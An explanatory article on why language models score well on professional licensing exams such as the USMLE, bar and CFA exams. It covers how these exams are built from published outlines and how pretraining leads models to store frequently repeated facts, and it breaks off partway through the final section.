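# Why language models can pass professional licensing exams, and what their scores show

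## Licensing exams, language models and what "passing" has meant

A licensing exam is a test that a person must pass, along with meeting other requirements, before they may practise a profession. In the United States, doctors, lawyers, dentists, pharmacists, accountants and engineers all face one. These exams are meant to protect the public from unsafe practitioners. Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) write in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, published in *Academic Medicine*, that examiners in medicine choose the form and content of the test so that a score supports conclusions about the skills that safe practice needs. All five then worked at the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), a co-sponsor of the American medical licensing exam.

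Most of the evidence about language models comes from two American exams. One is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts called Steps. Students usually take Step 1, on basic science, after two years of medical school. They take Step 2 Clinical Knowledge in the fourth year and Step 3 after graduation, once they have worked as doctors for some months. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) puts the dedicated study time for Step 1 alone at 300 to 400 hours.

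Lawyers in most states take the Uniform Bar Exam, which combines multiple-choice questions, essays and practical writing tasks. The multiple-choice section has about 200 questions and typically counts for half the score. According to *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022), the typical candidate has seven years of higher education and spends weeks or months preparing, and about one in five still fails the first time. A license always requires more than passing an exam. A doctor must also finish medical school and a residency, which is years of hospital work in which senior doctors watch the trainee do things no written test covers.

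### Items, distractors and question banks

Examiners call a single exam question an item. A multiple-choice item has a text that poses the problem and a set of answer options, usually with one correct. Wrong options written to be plausible are called distractors, and much of the skill in writing items lies in creating them.

Bommarito and Katz reproduce a good example, a public sample question from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes most American bar exam material. A train has hit a man's car at an unguarded crossing. He sues the railroad, and the dispute turns on whether the train whistled. The railroad calls a woman who has lived nearby for 15 years. She was away that day, but she will say that the train always whistles when she is at home. Candidates must decide whether the court may hear her testimony. The right answer is yes, as evidence of a routine practice. One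 wrong answer is no, because she has no personal knowledge of the accident, which appeals to anyone who half remembers that witnesses must have seen what they describe. Another is no, because habit evidence covers people and not businesses, which misstates a real rule. The third is yes, because she is reporting "present sense impressions", but that doctrine concerns remarks people make while an event is happening. Since two of the four options are yes, a candidate who senses that the testimony should be allowed but doesn't know the rule has to guess between them.

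People preparing for these exams practise on question banks, which are collections of questions with explanations that companies sell or give away. *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* (Gilson, Safranek and colleagues, 2023) used questions from AMBOSS, a large medical question bank that then held more than 2,700 questions for Step 1 and 3,150 for Step 2. AMBOSS rates each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, offers a hint, and shows how other users did. Questions in a bank follow the exam's style and cover its topics, but the bank's publisher writes them, so they may be harder or easier than the real ones.

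### Language models, pretraining and benchmarks

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on language models. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers gather an enormous collection of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of that text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows, and repeats this across the whole collection. A model can more easily complete a sentence naming the usual treatment for a disease if its parameters encode that treatment.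 Training to predict text therefore favors parameters that store what the text contains, even though no step teaches medicine or law as such.

Later stages of training turn this predictor into a model that responds to questions. For the models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI had people compare alternative responses, then trained the models to produce responses more like the preferred ones. Newer "reasoning models" get further training to write out intermediate steps before answering.

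A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. An exam becomes a benchmark when someone compiles its questions and scores models' answers against the answer key. The best-known benchmark in this field is MedQA, which consists mostly of questions from USMLE preparation sites. A benchmark produces only a percentage and has no pass mark of its own, so anyone who says that a model "passed" has to use a pass mark from another source.

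### The scores from 2022 to 2026

In December 2022 Bommarito and Katz bought the bar examiners' own practice material and gave a full multiple-choice exam to GPT-3.5, the model generation behind the first ChatGPT. It answered 50.3% correctly, while guessing would give 25% and human test takers average 68%. That was the best result from 107 mock exams run with different instructions and settings, and the model did best when asked to rank its top three choices. Its first or second choice was right 71% of the time, which suggests that it could often rule out the weaker wrong answers but then picked the most plausible one. Bommarito and Katz predicted that a language model would pass the multiple-choice section in the near future.

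A few months later, in 2023, Katz and colleagues reported that GPT-4 had scored 297 out of 400 on the whole Uniform Bar Exam, a figure that *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT's performance based on specific signaling words and phrases* repeats. The score was initially ranked near the 90th percentile of test takers, but later work disputed that ranking, as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts. In medicine, GPT-4 beat the approximate passing score on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) by more than 20 points, according to the review *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*.

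The highest claimed scores come from OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search engine for doctors. According to the company's list of announcements, OpenEvidence became the first AI to score above 90% on the USMLE in July 2023. In an August 2025 press release, OpenEvidence (2025) announced a score of 100% on the same exam. Its September 2026 claim was about a different test, MedQA. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that the company's new model, Darwin, correctly answered all 660 MedQA questions put to it, at a time when leading general-purpose models were already above 99%. The company called this the first perfect MedQA score in history, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. OpenEvidence also cautioned that the benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas doctors use such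 tools to aid their own judgement.

Language models have improved similarly on finance exams. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams lead to a professional credential rather than a legally required licence, but they too test a published curriculum, in three levels of increasing complexity. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 980 questions from mock exams. GPT-3.5 failed every level and GPT-4 failed Level III, while the six newer reasoning models passed all three. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I, and GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II. On the Level III questions that require a written response to a case, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92.0%.

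Scores on accountancy exams are more uneven, though they come from older models. *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (2025) covers India's chartered accountancy papers. At the intermediate level, GPT-4o scored about 87% in auditing and ethics but 20% in taxation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93% and 20%. The scores in these subjects mostly move in steps of one fifteenth, which suggests that each subject had roughly 15 questions, so a single answer shifts a score by nearly seven points. Even so, a gap of 67 points or more is too large to be explained by the small number of questions. Tax questions combine arithmetic with national rules that legislators often change, and both are probably harder to learn from general text than the principles of auditing.

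### Three meanings of "passed the exam"

In early 2023 it was widely reported that ChatGPT had passed the USMLE, and the American Medical Association repeated the claim in the headline *ChatGPT passed the USMLE. What does it mean for med ed?* Yaneva and colleagues pointed out that none of the systems in these stories had been tested on an actual USMLE exam, because the live questions are secure and outside researchers cannot get them. The exam programme had already objected in February 2023 that there was "insufficient evidence" that AI could pass (USMLE, 2023). It also called ChatGPT's success on the practice questions unsurprising, because those questions largely represent medical knowledge that anyone can find online.

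Reports that a model passed a licensing exam have covered three different procedures. Some researchers gave the model sample questions that the examiners had released. Others used questions from a question bank, or from a benchmark built from such material. Still others gave the model a whole exam and applied the exam's own scoring rules, which is the procedure most readers would imagine.

Kung and colleagues took 376 sample items that the USMLE programme had put online in June 2022, removed those with images, and entered the rest into ChatGPT. Physicians then graded each response as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. On Step 1 items in their original multiple-choice form, ChatGPT scored 55.8% with indeterminate responses left out and 36.1% with them counted as wrong. (Yaneva and colleagues quote the higher figure as 55.1%.) Out of every 100 items, the model got about 36 right and 29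 wrong, and gave no gradable answer to the other 35. The USMLE counts an unanswered item as wrong, so the lower figure is the one to compare with a student's score. The choice mattered most on Step 3, because counting indeterminate responses as wrong lowered the score from 61.3% to 55.7%, below the roughly 60% that people use as a stand-in for the pass mark.

Gilson and colleagues used the NBME's free sample items for Steps 1 and 2 in the same winter. ChatGPT scored 64.4% on Step 1, nearly double the stricter of Kung's two figures. They also gave it 100 AMBOSS questions for each Step, and it scored 44% on Step 1 and 42% on Step 2. The Step 1 result put it at the 30th percentile of AMBOSS users, and adding the bank's hint to each question raised it to the 66th. The paper's results could therefore be reported as a pass or a clear fail, depending on which were chosen.

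Yaneva and colleagues then repeated the exercise more carefully. They used all 377 sample items, including those with images ChatGPT could not process, and submitted each one three times in a fresh session. A response counted as correct only if it gave the right option and no other, as in the real exam.

| Study | Questions given to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kung and colleagues | Sample items, indeterminate responses left out | 55.8% | 59.1% |
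| Kung and colleagues | Sample items, indeterminate responses counted as wrong | 36.1% | 56.9% |
| Gilson and colleagues | Sample items | 64.4% | 57.8% |
| Gilson and colleagues | AMBOSS question bank | 44% | 42% |
| Yaneva and colleagues | Sample items, three runs | 60.8–64.2% | 67.5–71.7% |

Over repeated runs, ChatGPT answered 76 of the 377 items (20%) correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, which a single run could not have shown. On Step 1, 26 of the 120 items changed between runs, but the overall score moved by only about three points because gains on some items cancelled losses on others. So even with a fairly stable total, a student who asked ChatGPT the same question twice could get different answers.

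ChatGPT scored between 41% and 52%, well above chance, on the 27 Step 1 items that originally came with a picture or graph, even though it was not given the images. It sometimes described graphs it had never received. Either the images were not needed for those items or the text gave enough away, but the study could not determine which.

A whole exam differs from these samples in length and scoring, and both affect what "pass" means. A live Step 1 has about 280 items and Step 3 about 503, against 120 and 137 in the samples. Examiners build each version to a detailed specification and then equate it, which means adjusting scores statistically so that a candidate with an easier version needs more correct answers for the same score. The pass mark is set on this adjusted scale, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage of correct answers. The bar exam works similarly. In an example from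 Bommarito and Katz, a raw score of around 60% becomes 133 after scaling, which would be enough to pass in New York.

Sample question sets are not controlled this tightly. Yaneva and colleagues found that the sets for Steps 1 and 2 were about as hard as the real exams, but the Step 3 set was noticeably easier. ChatGPT scored 58% to 64% on the Step 3 set over three runs, and in at least two of them it would probably have scored below 60% on a live Step 3. Step 3 also includes an interactive simulation of patient care, which ChatGPT had not taken. The researchers concluded only that its results looked consistent with passing Steps 1 and 2. Even those would be weak passes by human standards, since first-time candidates from accredited American medical schools average about two standard deviations above the pass mark.

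Applying a human pass mark to a model also calls for caution because item difficulty is measured on people, as the share of test takers who answer correctly. Yaneva and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT missed the items that students miss, and found correlations of only 0.22, 0.23 and 0.03 for the three Steps. Gilson and colleagues found a much stronger relationship on the AMBOSS Step 1 questions, from 9 of 14 correct at the easiest rating to none of 9 at the hardest. But those groups are small, and their Step 2 questions showed no statistically significant trend, so the weaker relationship is safer to believe.

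Benchmarks built from preparation material have the same problem as the question bank. An early Google model's score of 67.6% on MedQA was impressive, but it could not be converted to a pass or fail because nobody had shown that MedQA questions are as hard as USMLE questions.

Some studies outside medicine have tested models on whole exams. GPT-4's bar exam score covered the essays and practical tasks as well as the multiple-choice section. The CFA study used full-length mock exams for every level but had to take its pass marks from earlier research. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) explains that the CFA Institute does not publish the percentage candidates need, and that it may vary between question sets. Patel and colleagues required 70% overall and 60% in every topic for Level I, with lower thresholds for Level II and an average of 63% for Level III. A second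 language model marked the written answers, and the researchers warn that automated markers may favour long ones. Under these conditions, results near the pass mark can easily change. GPT-4o had scored 46.2% on the written part of Level III in an earlier study, which was a failing score. Patel and colleagues used a newer mock exam and a later version of the model, and got 66.7%.

### What has changed since 2023

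Most of these objections concerned models scoring close to 60%, where a few points of uncertainty over the pass mark could determine whether the model passed. No plausible equating would turn a score of 97% into a fail, and a stricter rule for unanswered items hardly matters when almost every answer is correct. Repeated runs agree more closely too. Patel and colleagues report a standard deviation of zero for Gemini 3.0 Pro's total on Level II, against 3.5 points for GPT-3.5, although individual answers can still change between runs when the total does not. Many current models also accept images, so researchers no longer have to exclude items that contain them.

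The test material has changed much less. *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination*, published in 2026, still used the NBME's free set of 120 sample questions as a "proxy" for Step 1. In a 2025 press release, OpenEvidence named the USMLE itself, but the live exam is closed to outsiders, so the company almost certainly meant published or practice questions. In its 2026 claim it named MedQA, which more accurately describes what a model did. A text benchmark like MedQA has no heart sounds or simulated patients, which the USMLE programme listed in 2023 among the things the early studies had left out.

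## How a licensing exam is built from a published body of knowledge

The USMLE programme keeps its live questions secret but publishes the exam's topics, the share of questions that each group of topics receives, and the tasks a question may involve. The NBME also offers its question-writing manual for free. Anyone can use these documents to start studying for the exam or writing practice material for it.

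### From a survey of practice to a weighted outline

Examiners start with a practice analysis, a study of what practitioners do. NBME's *2025/2026 Annual Transparency Report* describes one for the USMLE. From late 2025 a group of experts reviewed the exam's scope. The NBME then asked practising physicians which activities they perform, how often, and how critical each one is to safe care, with first results possible in the last quarter of 2026. Examiners typically repeat these studies every five to ten years, and the NBME expected no immediate changes to the exam's plan from this one. The bar examiners ran their own practice analysis in 2019, with answers from nearly 15,000 lawyers. They used it to design the NextGen bar exam, a successor to the Uniform Bar Exam, which they scheduled to begin in a first group of states in July 2026.

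Exam developers then turn what practitioners do into a list of topics. The outline that USMLE (2024) published for all three Steps has 18 major areas, most of them organ systems. Each area is divided into headings, which list the names of conditions and drugs. The cardiovascular system takes up two pages. The outline doesn't explain its entries. For example, it lists "papillary muscle rupture/dysfunction" among the diseases of the heart muscle, and students have to look up what it is. The entries are only examples, so a question may cover an unlisted disease.

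Each Step has its own weights for the areas. For Step 1, USMLE's *Step 1 Exam Content* gives one set of weight ranges by organ system and another by competency (what the candidate has to do). Every item counts toward both sets. The last column below assumes that the ranges apply to all 280 items.

| Step 1 category | Share of items | Out of 280 |
|---|---|---|
| **By system (selection)** | | |
| Reproductive and endocrine | 12–16% | 34–45 |
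| Respiratory and renal/urinary | 11–15% | 31–42 |
| Cardiovascular | 7–11% | 20–31 |
| Biostatistics and epidemiology | 4–6% | 11–17 |
| **By competency** | | |
| Applying foundational science | 60–70% | 168–196 |
| Diagnosis | 20–25% | 56–70 |
| Communication | 6–9% | 17–25 |
| Practice-based learning | 4–6% | 11–17 |

The figure of 280 is current. According to USMLE's *Test Delivery Software Updates for Step 2 CK and Step 1* (2026), the exam changed on May 14, 2026 from seven one-hour blocks of 40 items to 14 half-hour blocks of 20. Candidates still get 90 seconds per item.

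In the USMLE (2020) task list, "applying foundational science" covers finding the cause of a condition, identifying the process behind it, inferring the affected part of the body from a patient's symptoms, and recognising how a drug acts.

The weights change slowly. USMLE's *Content Description and General Information* (2019) put the cardiovascular share at 6–10% and the foundational science share at 52–62%. Some of the cardiovascular increase is probably due to reclassification, because the programme has since abolished a "general principles" category worth 13–17% and spread its content over the organ systems. The topics have changed even less. UMass Medical School's *USMLE Cardiovascular System* (2015) has the same line on drugs that harm the heart and circulation as the 2024 outline, including "adriamycin", a brand name for the cancer drug doxorubicin. The line on injuries lost one entry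 and gained another over those nine years.

In June 2026, the programme made a larger revision, expanding nutrition content in all three Steps. (The Step 1 ranges in the table date from shortly before this change.) Nutrition now accounts for 15–20% of Step 3 items, according to USMLE's *Step 3 Exam Content*, though each of these items also counts towards another area, such as the gastrointestinal system.

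The bar exam has a similar outline. In the multiple-choice section, the National Conference of Bar Examiners includes 25 scored questions on each of seven subjects: civil procedure, constitutional law, contracts, criminal law and procedure, evidence, real property, and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). The other 25 of the section's 200 questions are being tried out and don't count toward the score.

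The outline's evidence section lists "habit and routine practice", the topic of the train-whistle question described earlier. The law on this topic is Rule 406 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which is two sentences long. It lets a court admit a person's habit or an organisation's routine practice as evidence of what they did on a particular occasion, whether or not there was an eyewitness. Anyone who knows the rule can choose the right answer and reject two of the three distractors, the one about personal knowledge and the one about businesses.

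### How committees write and try out items

Volunteers write the USMLE's questions, and at the NBME's latest count 409 volunteers served on 38 committees and working groups. The fullest account of their work is *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009), and the NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026) still describes the same sequence, more briefly. The examiners look for topics with few questions and assign them to doctors and scientists, who each write about 50 new questions a year. An editor tidies the wording and removes clues that would help someone guess the answer. At a three-day meeting, the writer reads each question aloud, and the committee accepts, rewrites or deletes it. Committees typically accepted at least 90% of the questions.

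The NBME is researching the use of AI-generated "starter" questions, which committee members then correct and improve. Heather MacNew, a doctor who co-chairs a USMLE committee on acute care, told the NBME that many of these starters speed up the first draft, but she finds it easier to start from scratch when a question requires several layers of decisions.

Accepted items then go into live exams as unscored questions, which candidates cannot tell from the scored ones. At least 200 people answer each item. Examiners calculate its difficulty and its discrimination, which measures how strongly a right answer correlates with a high score on the whole exam. In 2009, an item generally advanced only if 30% to 97% of candidates answered it correctly and its discrimination was positive. A separate committee then had to approve it for scored use and review it again three years later.

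These statistics can expose mistakes that the committee missed. The *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021) describes an item where only 2% of test takers chose the official answer, while 91% of the strongest quarter chose a different one. The answer key was almost certainly wrong. In another example, the strongest quarter split 43% to 40% between two options, and people who chose the official answer did slightly worse on the test overall than those who didn't. That item probably had two correct answers, and the guide advises against scoring it until an expert has reviewed it.

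### The rules for writing an item

Billings and colleagues give five basic rules. An item should focus on an important point, and it should require the candidate to apply knowledge, not just recall an isolated fact. The question should be clear enough to answer from the case alone. All the options should be plausible and of the same kind, such as all diagnoses or all drugs. The writer should also check the item for technical flaws.

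Writers can check a question against the third rule by covering the options and trying to answer it. "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" fails because, without the options, it could be about the disease's inheritance, symptoms or treatment.

Many of the technical flaws help people who are good at taking tests. The right answer may be longer than the others because the writer qualified it to make it strictly true. It may repeat a word from the case, as when a patient describes the world as "unreal" and the answer is "derealization". Writers also tend to produce distractors by varying the right answer, so the option that has the most in common with the others is often correct.

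Distractors don't have to be false. In one of the guide's examples, a man has had four days of spreading weakness after a respiratory infection. Experts would agree that Guillain-Barré syndrome is the most likely diagnosis, but would consider the other four options somewhat likely. The NBME now uses only this "one best answer" format. It stopped using questions that ask for every true option because candidates too often had to guess how true an option had to be for the question's writer to count it as true.

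The rules have been stable too. The rule about applying knowledge has the same wording in the manual's current sixth edition as in an extract from the third edition, *Test-Item Writing*, from the Medical College of Wisconsin.

### From a line of the outline to a question

An item writer can turn the outline's entry on papillary muscle rupture into an item in a few steps. The papillary muscles are small muscles inside the heart that keep its valves from opening the wrong way. Two of them, the anterolateral and the posteromedial, hold the mitral valve on the left side. Cardiology textbooks explain that the anterolateral muscle usually receives blood from two arteries, while the posteromedial muscle usually depends on one, the posterior descending artery. A single blocked artery is therefore more likely to destroy the posteromedial muscle. If the muscle tears a few days after a heart attack,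 the valve leaks and fluid backs up into the lungs.

The writer now picks a task from the competency list, such as reasoning from a patient's symptoms to the part of the body involved, and describes a patient without naming the condition:

> A 68-year-old woman is in the hospital 4 days after a myocardial infarction. She suddenly becomes short of breath. Her pulse is 118/min and her blood pressure is 84/50 mm Hg. Examination shows crackles in both lungs and a new holosystolic murmur that is loudest at the apex and radiates to the axilla. Blockage of which of the following arteries most likely led to this complication?
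>
> (A) Acute marginal
> (B) Left anterior descending
> (C) Left circumflex
> (D) Posterior descending

The answer is D. To reach it by reasoning, a candidate has to recognise a leaking mitral valve from the murmur, connect it with the heart attack, remember which papillary muscle is more vulnerable and name the artery that supplies it. A candidate might choose the left anterior descending artery because it is a very common site of blockage in heart attacks. A blockage there can also tear the wall between the heart's two lower chambers, which causes a sudden murmur too, but usually one loudest beside the breastbone. The circumflex artery helps supply the other papillary muscle. The acute marginal artery branches off the right coronary artery, as the posterior descending artery does in most people, so a candidate who remembers only that much might choose it. Picking the option that shares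 the most words with the others leads to the wrong answer, B, which shares "left" with one option and "descending" with another.

A writer could change the patient's age, sex and pulse without changing the knowledge a candidate needs. The writer could also use the same line of the outline for items on the expected murmur, the best test to confirm the diagnosis or the right treatment.

### The exam as a sample

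A limited number of topics in the outline, a limited list of tasks and a fixed format together bound the set of possible questions. Writers can word these questions in countless ways, but the questions test far fewer facts and inferences. No exam can include every question, so examiners draw a sample and use the score to estimate how the candidate would do on the whole set. Billings and colleagues recommend broad sampling, typically with 100 or more questions.

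The size of the sample determines how much luck is involved. Suppose a candidate could answer a share p of all possible items, and the exam contains n items drawn independently at random. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the candidate's score and p, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a candidate who knows 65% of the material and takes a 280-item exam, the standard error of the score is √(0.65 × 0.35/280) = 0.0285, or about 2.9 percentage points. The score would fall between 59% and 71% about 95% of the time. The USMLE programme's *Scores & Transcripts* page puts the passing mark at approximately 60%. If it were exactly 60%, this candidate would fail about 4% of the time. On a 120-item set, the size of the free Step 1 sample, the standard error is 4.4 points and the same candidate would fail about one time in eight.

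*Why does the USMLE use experimental items?* (2020), a post on the medical education blog The Sheriff of Sodium, points out that trial items don't count towards a candidate's score, so the real calculation would use fewer than 280 items. If 40 were on trial, the standard error would be 3.1 points. The weights reduce it somewhat, because they prevent a candidate who is weak in cardiology from getting an exam that is half cardiology. The formula covers only the chance variation in which questions a candidate gets, not whether a high score predicts good work with patients.

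### Equivalent forms and the passing mark

Different candidates get different questions, so examiners need many versions, or forms, of the same exam. Staff assemble several forms at a time from the pool, giving each topic the same weight on every form. In the 2009 account, a committee then checked that no form had too much or too little of any topic. Examiners already know from trial use how hard each item is, so they can equate the forms, which means adjusting for differences in difficulty. In a simplified example, if similar groups of candidates average 74% on one form and 72% on another, a score of 60% on the first is roughly equivalent to 58% on the second.

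Setting the passing mark takes judgement. For the USMLE, panels of doctors and educators look at previously used questions and estimate how likely a barely competent candidate would be to answer each one correctly. If their estimates for three questions are 80%, 55% and 45%, such a candidate's expected score is 1.8 out of 3, or 60%. The panels then see how real candidates did, reconsider their idea of "barely competent" and repeat the exercise on a new set of questions. The people who make the final decision also look at trends in scores and at surveys of licensing boards, teachers and candidates about the current standard.

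The USMLE programme reviews each passing mark about every three years, and no fixed share of candidates has to fail. It left the Step 1 mark unchanged in December 2024 (USMLE, *No change to minimum passing standard for Step 1*, 2024) and raised the Step 2 CK mark from 214 to 218 on its three-digit scale in July 2025 (USMLE, *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025*, 2025).

### Why examiners prefer settled knowledge

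Someone who fails a licensing exam can lose a career, and the state may have to defend its refusal of a licence in court. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), a case about an applicant's character rather than an exam, the US Supreme Court held that a state may demand high standards, but that any requirement must have a rational connection with fitness to practise. A practice analysis helps to show that connection, and one reason the NBME gives for the current study is to keep the USMLE "defensible".

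The same concern affects which questions are kept. If experts disagree about a treatment, a candidate who loses the point has a reasonable complaint, and the item will probably also do badly in its trial because strong candidates will split between two answers. New findings also take time to reach the exam, since an item has to be written, edited, discussed, tried on at least 200 people and approved before it can count. Examiners revise content when guidelines change, but an exam made this way will mostly contain knowledge that well-prepared candidates already share.

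Examiners publish the outline to be fair to candidates, who come from hundreds of schools in many countries. Without it, those whose teachers happened to know the exam would have an advantage. A stable format lets examiners compare scores from year to year and keeps candidates from losing points because the screen is unfamiliar. Even for the change to shorter blocks in May 2026, the programme kept the content, the number of items and the length of the day the same, and published a new tutorial.

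### The exam-preparation industry

The USMLE programme states that its content description is not meant as a study guide, but publishers and students use it as one. When a topic list hardly changes in nine years, a company can write an explanation or a practice question once and sell it for years with small updates.

Textbooks explain the subject in full. Review books cover only what is likely to come up on the exam, which the trade calls "high-yield" material. The best-known review book, *First Aid for the USMLE Step 1*, is organized much like the outline, with chapters on general subjects such as biochemistry and pharmacology, followed by a chapter for each organ system or group of systems. Flash cards break the same material into single facts, and many students share large sets of them for free through the program Anki. Question banks such as AMBOSS present the facts as patient cases.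 The two papillary muscles and their blood supply could easily appear in all four kinds of product.

Companies offer exam preparation in several professions. Osmosis, an education company, offers a question bank, flash cards and high-yield notes, and lists exam preparation for doctors, nurses and physician assistants. Another company, Lecturio, uses *PANCE Blueprint 2025–2026* (2026) to advise physician assistant schools on what to teach, starting from the fact that 18% of the licensing exam concerns choosing the most likely diagnosis. The tutoring company Yousmle has even condensed the NBME's manual for question writers into nine tips for candidates. In law, candidates can buy review courses from companies and practice questions from the bar examiners.

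None of this requires access to live questions. Some questions do leak, and partly for that reason the programme will limit testing to fixed dates from January 2029 (USMLE, 2026).

### Application, essays and simulations

Candidates need more than the facts on the outline to do well on these exams. The USMLE programme says that some Step 1 items test factual knowledge alone, but most require candidates to interpret graphs and tables, identify specimens or solve problems by applying scientific principles.

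The programme's own samples suggest that "application" covers a wide range, though. In a multiple-choice question from the 2019 booklet, a man who had a heart attack two months ago gets chest pain on exertion, and candidates must say how a beta blocker would help. The answer is that it makes the heart muscle contract less forcefully. Anyone who has learned how beta blockers relieve this kind of pain can ignore his smoking, his aspirin and the rest of the case. Another sample also has a single best answer, but finding it depends much more on the details of the patient. A man who grew up in sub-Saharan Africa has blood in his urine, calcium deposits near the bladder and inflamed tissue in a biopsy, and candidates must combine these clues to identify schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection.

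Other parts of licensing exams fit the description less well. Step 3 includes 13 or 14 simulations of patient care, each with a time limit of 10 or 20 minutes, and candidates have no list of options to choose from. The Uniform Bar Exam has six essays and two practical tasks. For the practical tasks, the examiners supply the relevant law and the client's documents, so memorised rules matter much less. Britain tests many foreign-trained doctors in a series of short consultations with actors playing patients. The USMLE had a similar practical exam, Step 2 Clinical Skills, but suspended it during the pandemic in 2020 and abolished it in 2021.

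## How the exam's source texts are learned by a model

The textbooks, review books and court rules behind a licensing exam are in a language model's training data as plain text, mixed in with everything else its developers collected. The model learns exam facts, as it learns song lyrics, because they help it predict the next token.

### From predicting a word to storing a fact

Take the sentence "The posteromedial papillary muscle receives its blood from the posterior descending artery." When the model reaches "from the", it assigns some probability p to the token that really comes next, "posterior". The training procedure then computes a penalty of −log p. If p is 0.01 the penalty is 4.6, and if p is 0.5 it is 0.7. Over the whole collection, the procedure tries to lower the total

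L = −Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where tᵢ is a token and t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it. For every parameter, the procedure works out whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would lower the penalty, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. The push on the right token's score is 1 − p. A sentence that the model already predicts well therefore changes it very little, and a surprising one changes it more.

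The name of the muscle is the only real clue to the artery in this sentence, so the penalty falls only if the parameters come to link the two. Many researchers look for such links in the model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its parameters. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work that treats these layers as key-value memories. In this view, a unit responds to a pattern in the text so far (the key), such as a mention of the muscle, and raises the scores of certain next tokens (the value). This is a simplification, since a fact usually involves many units and each unit takes part in many facts.

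A model rarely learns a fact from one reading. In 2024, Chang and colleagues inserted fictional facts into a model's pretraining data and tracked the probabilities the model gave them. According to the summary in *Facts in Stats* (2025), each exposure produced a small gain that gradually decayed unless the fact appeared again. Training on other text changes the same parameters, so the model retains a fact only if new documents repeat it often enough to offset the decay.

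A language model is likely to retain the facts tested on a licensing exam. Many documents repeat them in different wordings, and they nearly always connect the same things, such as a finding with a disease, a disease with a drug, or the rule against hearsay with its exception for present sense impressions. Researchers have tested the effects of repetition, varied wording, and consistent connections separately, mostly on other kinds of fact.

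### How often a fact appears, and how consistently

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect of repetition. For trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they used software to count the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, here Dante and Florence. The count is rough. They checked 300 such documents by hand and found that a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters and published training data, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned the pair, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

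People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts aren't simply harder. The best reason to think that repetition causes the difference is an experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice on a large collection of web text. The second time, they left out every document relevant to a sample of the questions, about 30% of the collection. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents. It barely changed on those that had lost few, which neither version could answer well.

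They also extrapolated that models would need to be at least thousands of times larger to answer questions about rare facts well. The forecast depended on training methods staying the same, and models have since improved far more than size alone would explain.

The link with frequency holds in medicine too. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, tested models on 59 abbreviations from hospital notes and estimated how many training documents used each one in its medical sense. The correlation between that number and accuracy was 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model. Larger models did better on the rare terms. But *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a model gained or lost during pretraining, and that when a fact appeared in training might also matter.

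In a second test, Jia and colleagues counted documents for and against 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. Among the documents in one large collection that took a side, 61% supported the claim that fluoride causes cancer and 66% the claim that magnets help arthritis. None of the three models whose training data they could search denied either claim. Across the 12 claims, a model's tendency to repeat a falsehood was more closely related to the share of documents supporting it than to their number. Twelve claims is a small sample, but the result fits the mechanism, because documents that disagree push the same parameters in opposite directions. Exam facts mostly don't have this problem, because examiners avoid questions on which experts disagree, so the texts covering the examined facts tend to agree too.

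### How many ways it is put

Repetition alone can leave a model able to recite a text but not use it. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises a large body of work showing that repeating a passage in training reliably makes a model more likely to reproduce it word for word, but that too much repetition can harm the model's performance.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, distinguished a model's ability to recite a text from its ability to answer questions about it. They invented 100,000 people, each with a six-sentence biography giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a small model from scratch on the biographies and then taught it to answer questions about half of the people. They tested it with questions about the other half, whom it had seen only in the biographies.

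With one biography per person, the model predicted the facts in the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. A model five times the size and 1,350 passes over the text did not help. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Accuracy was only 41% when the five versions were worded differently but kept their sentences in the same order.

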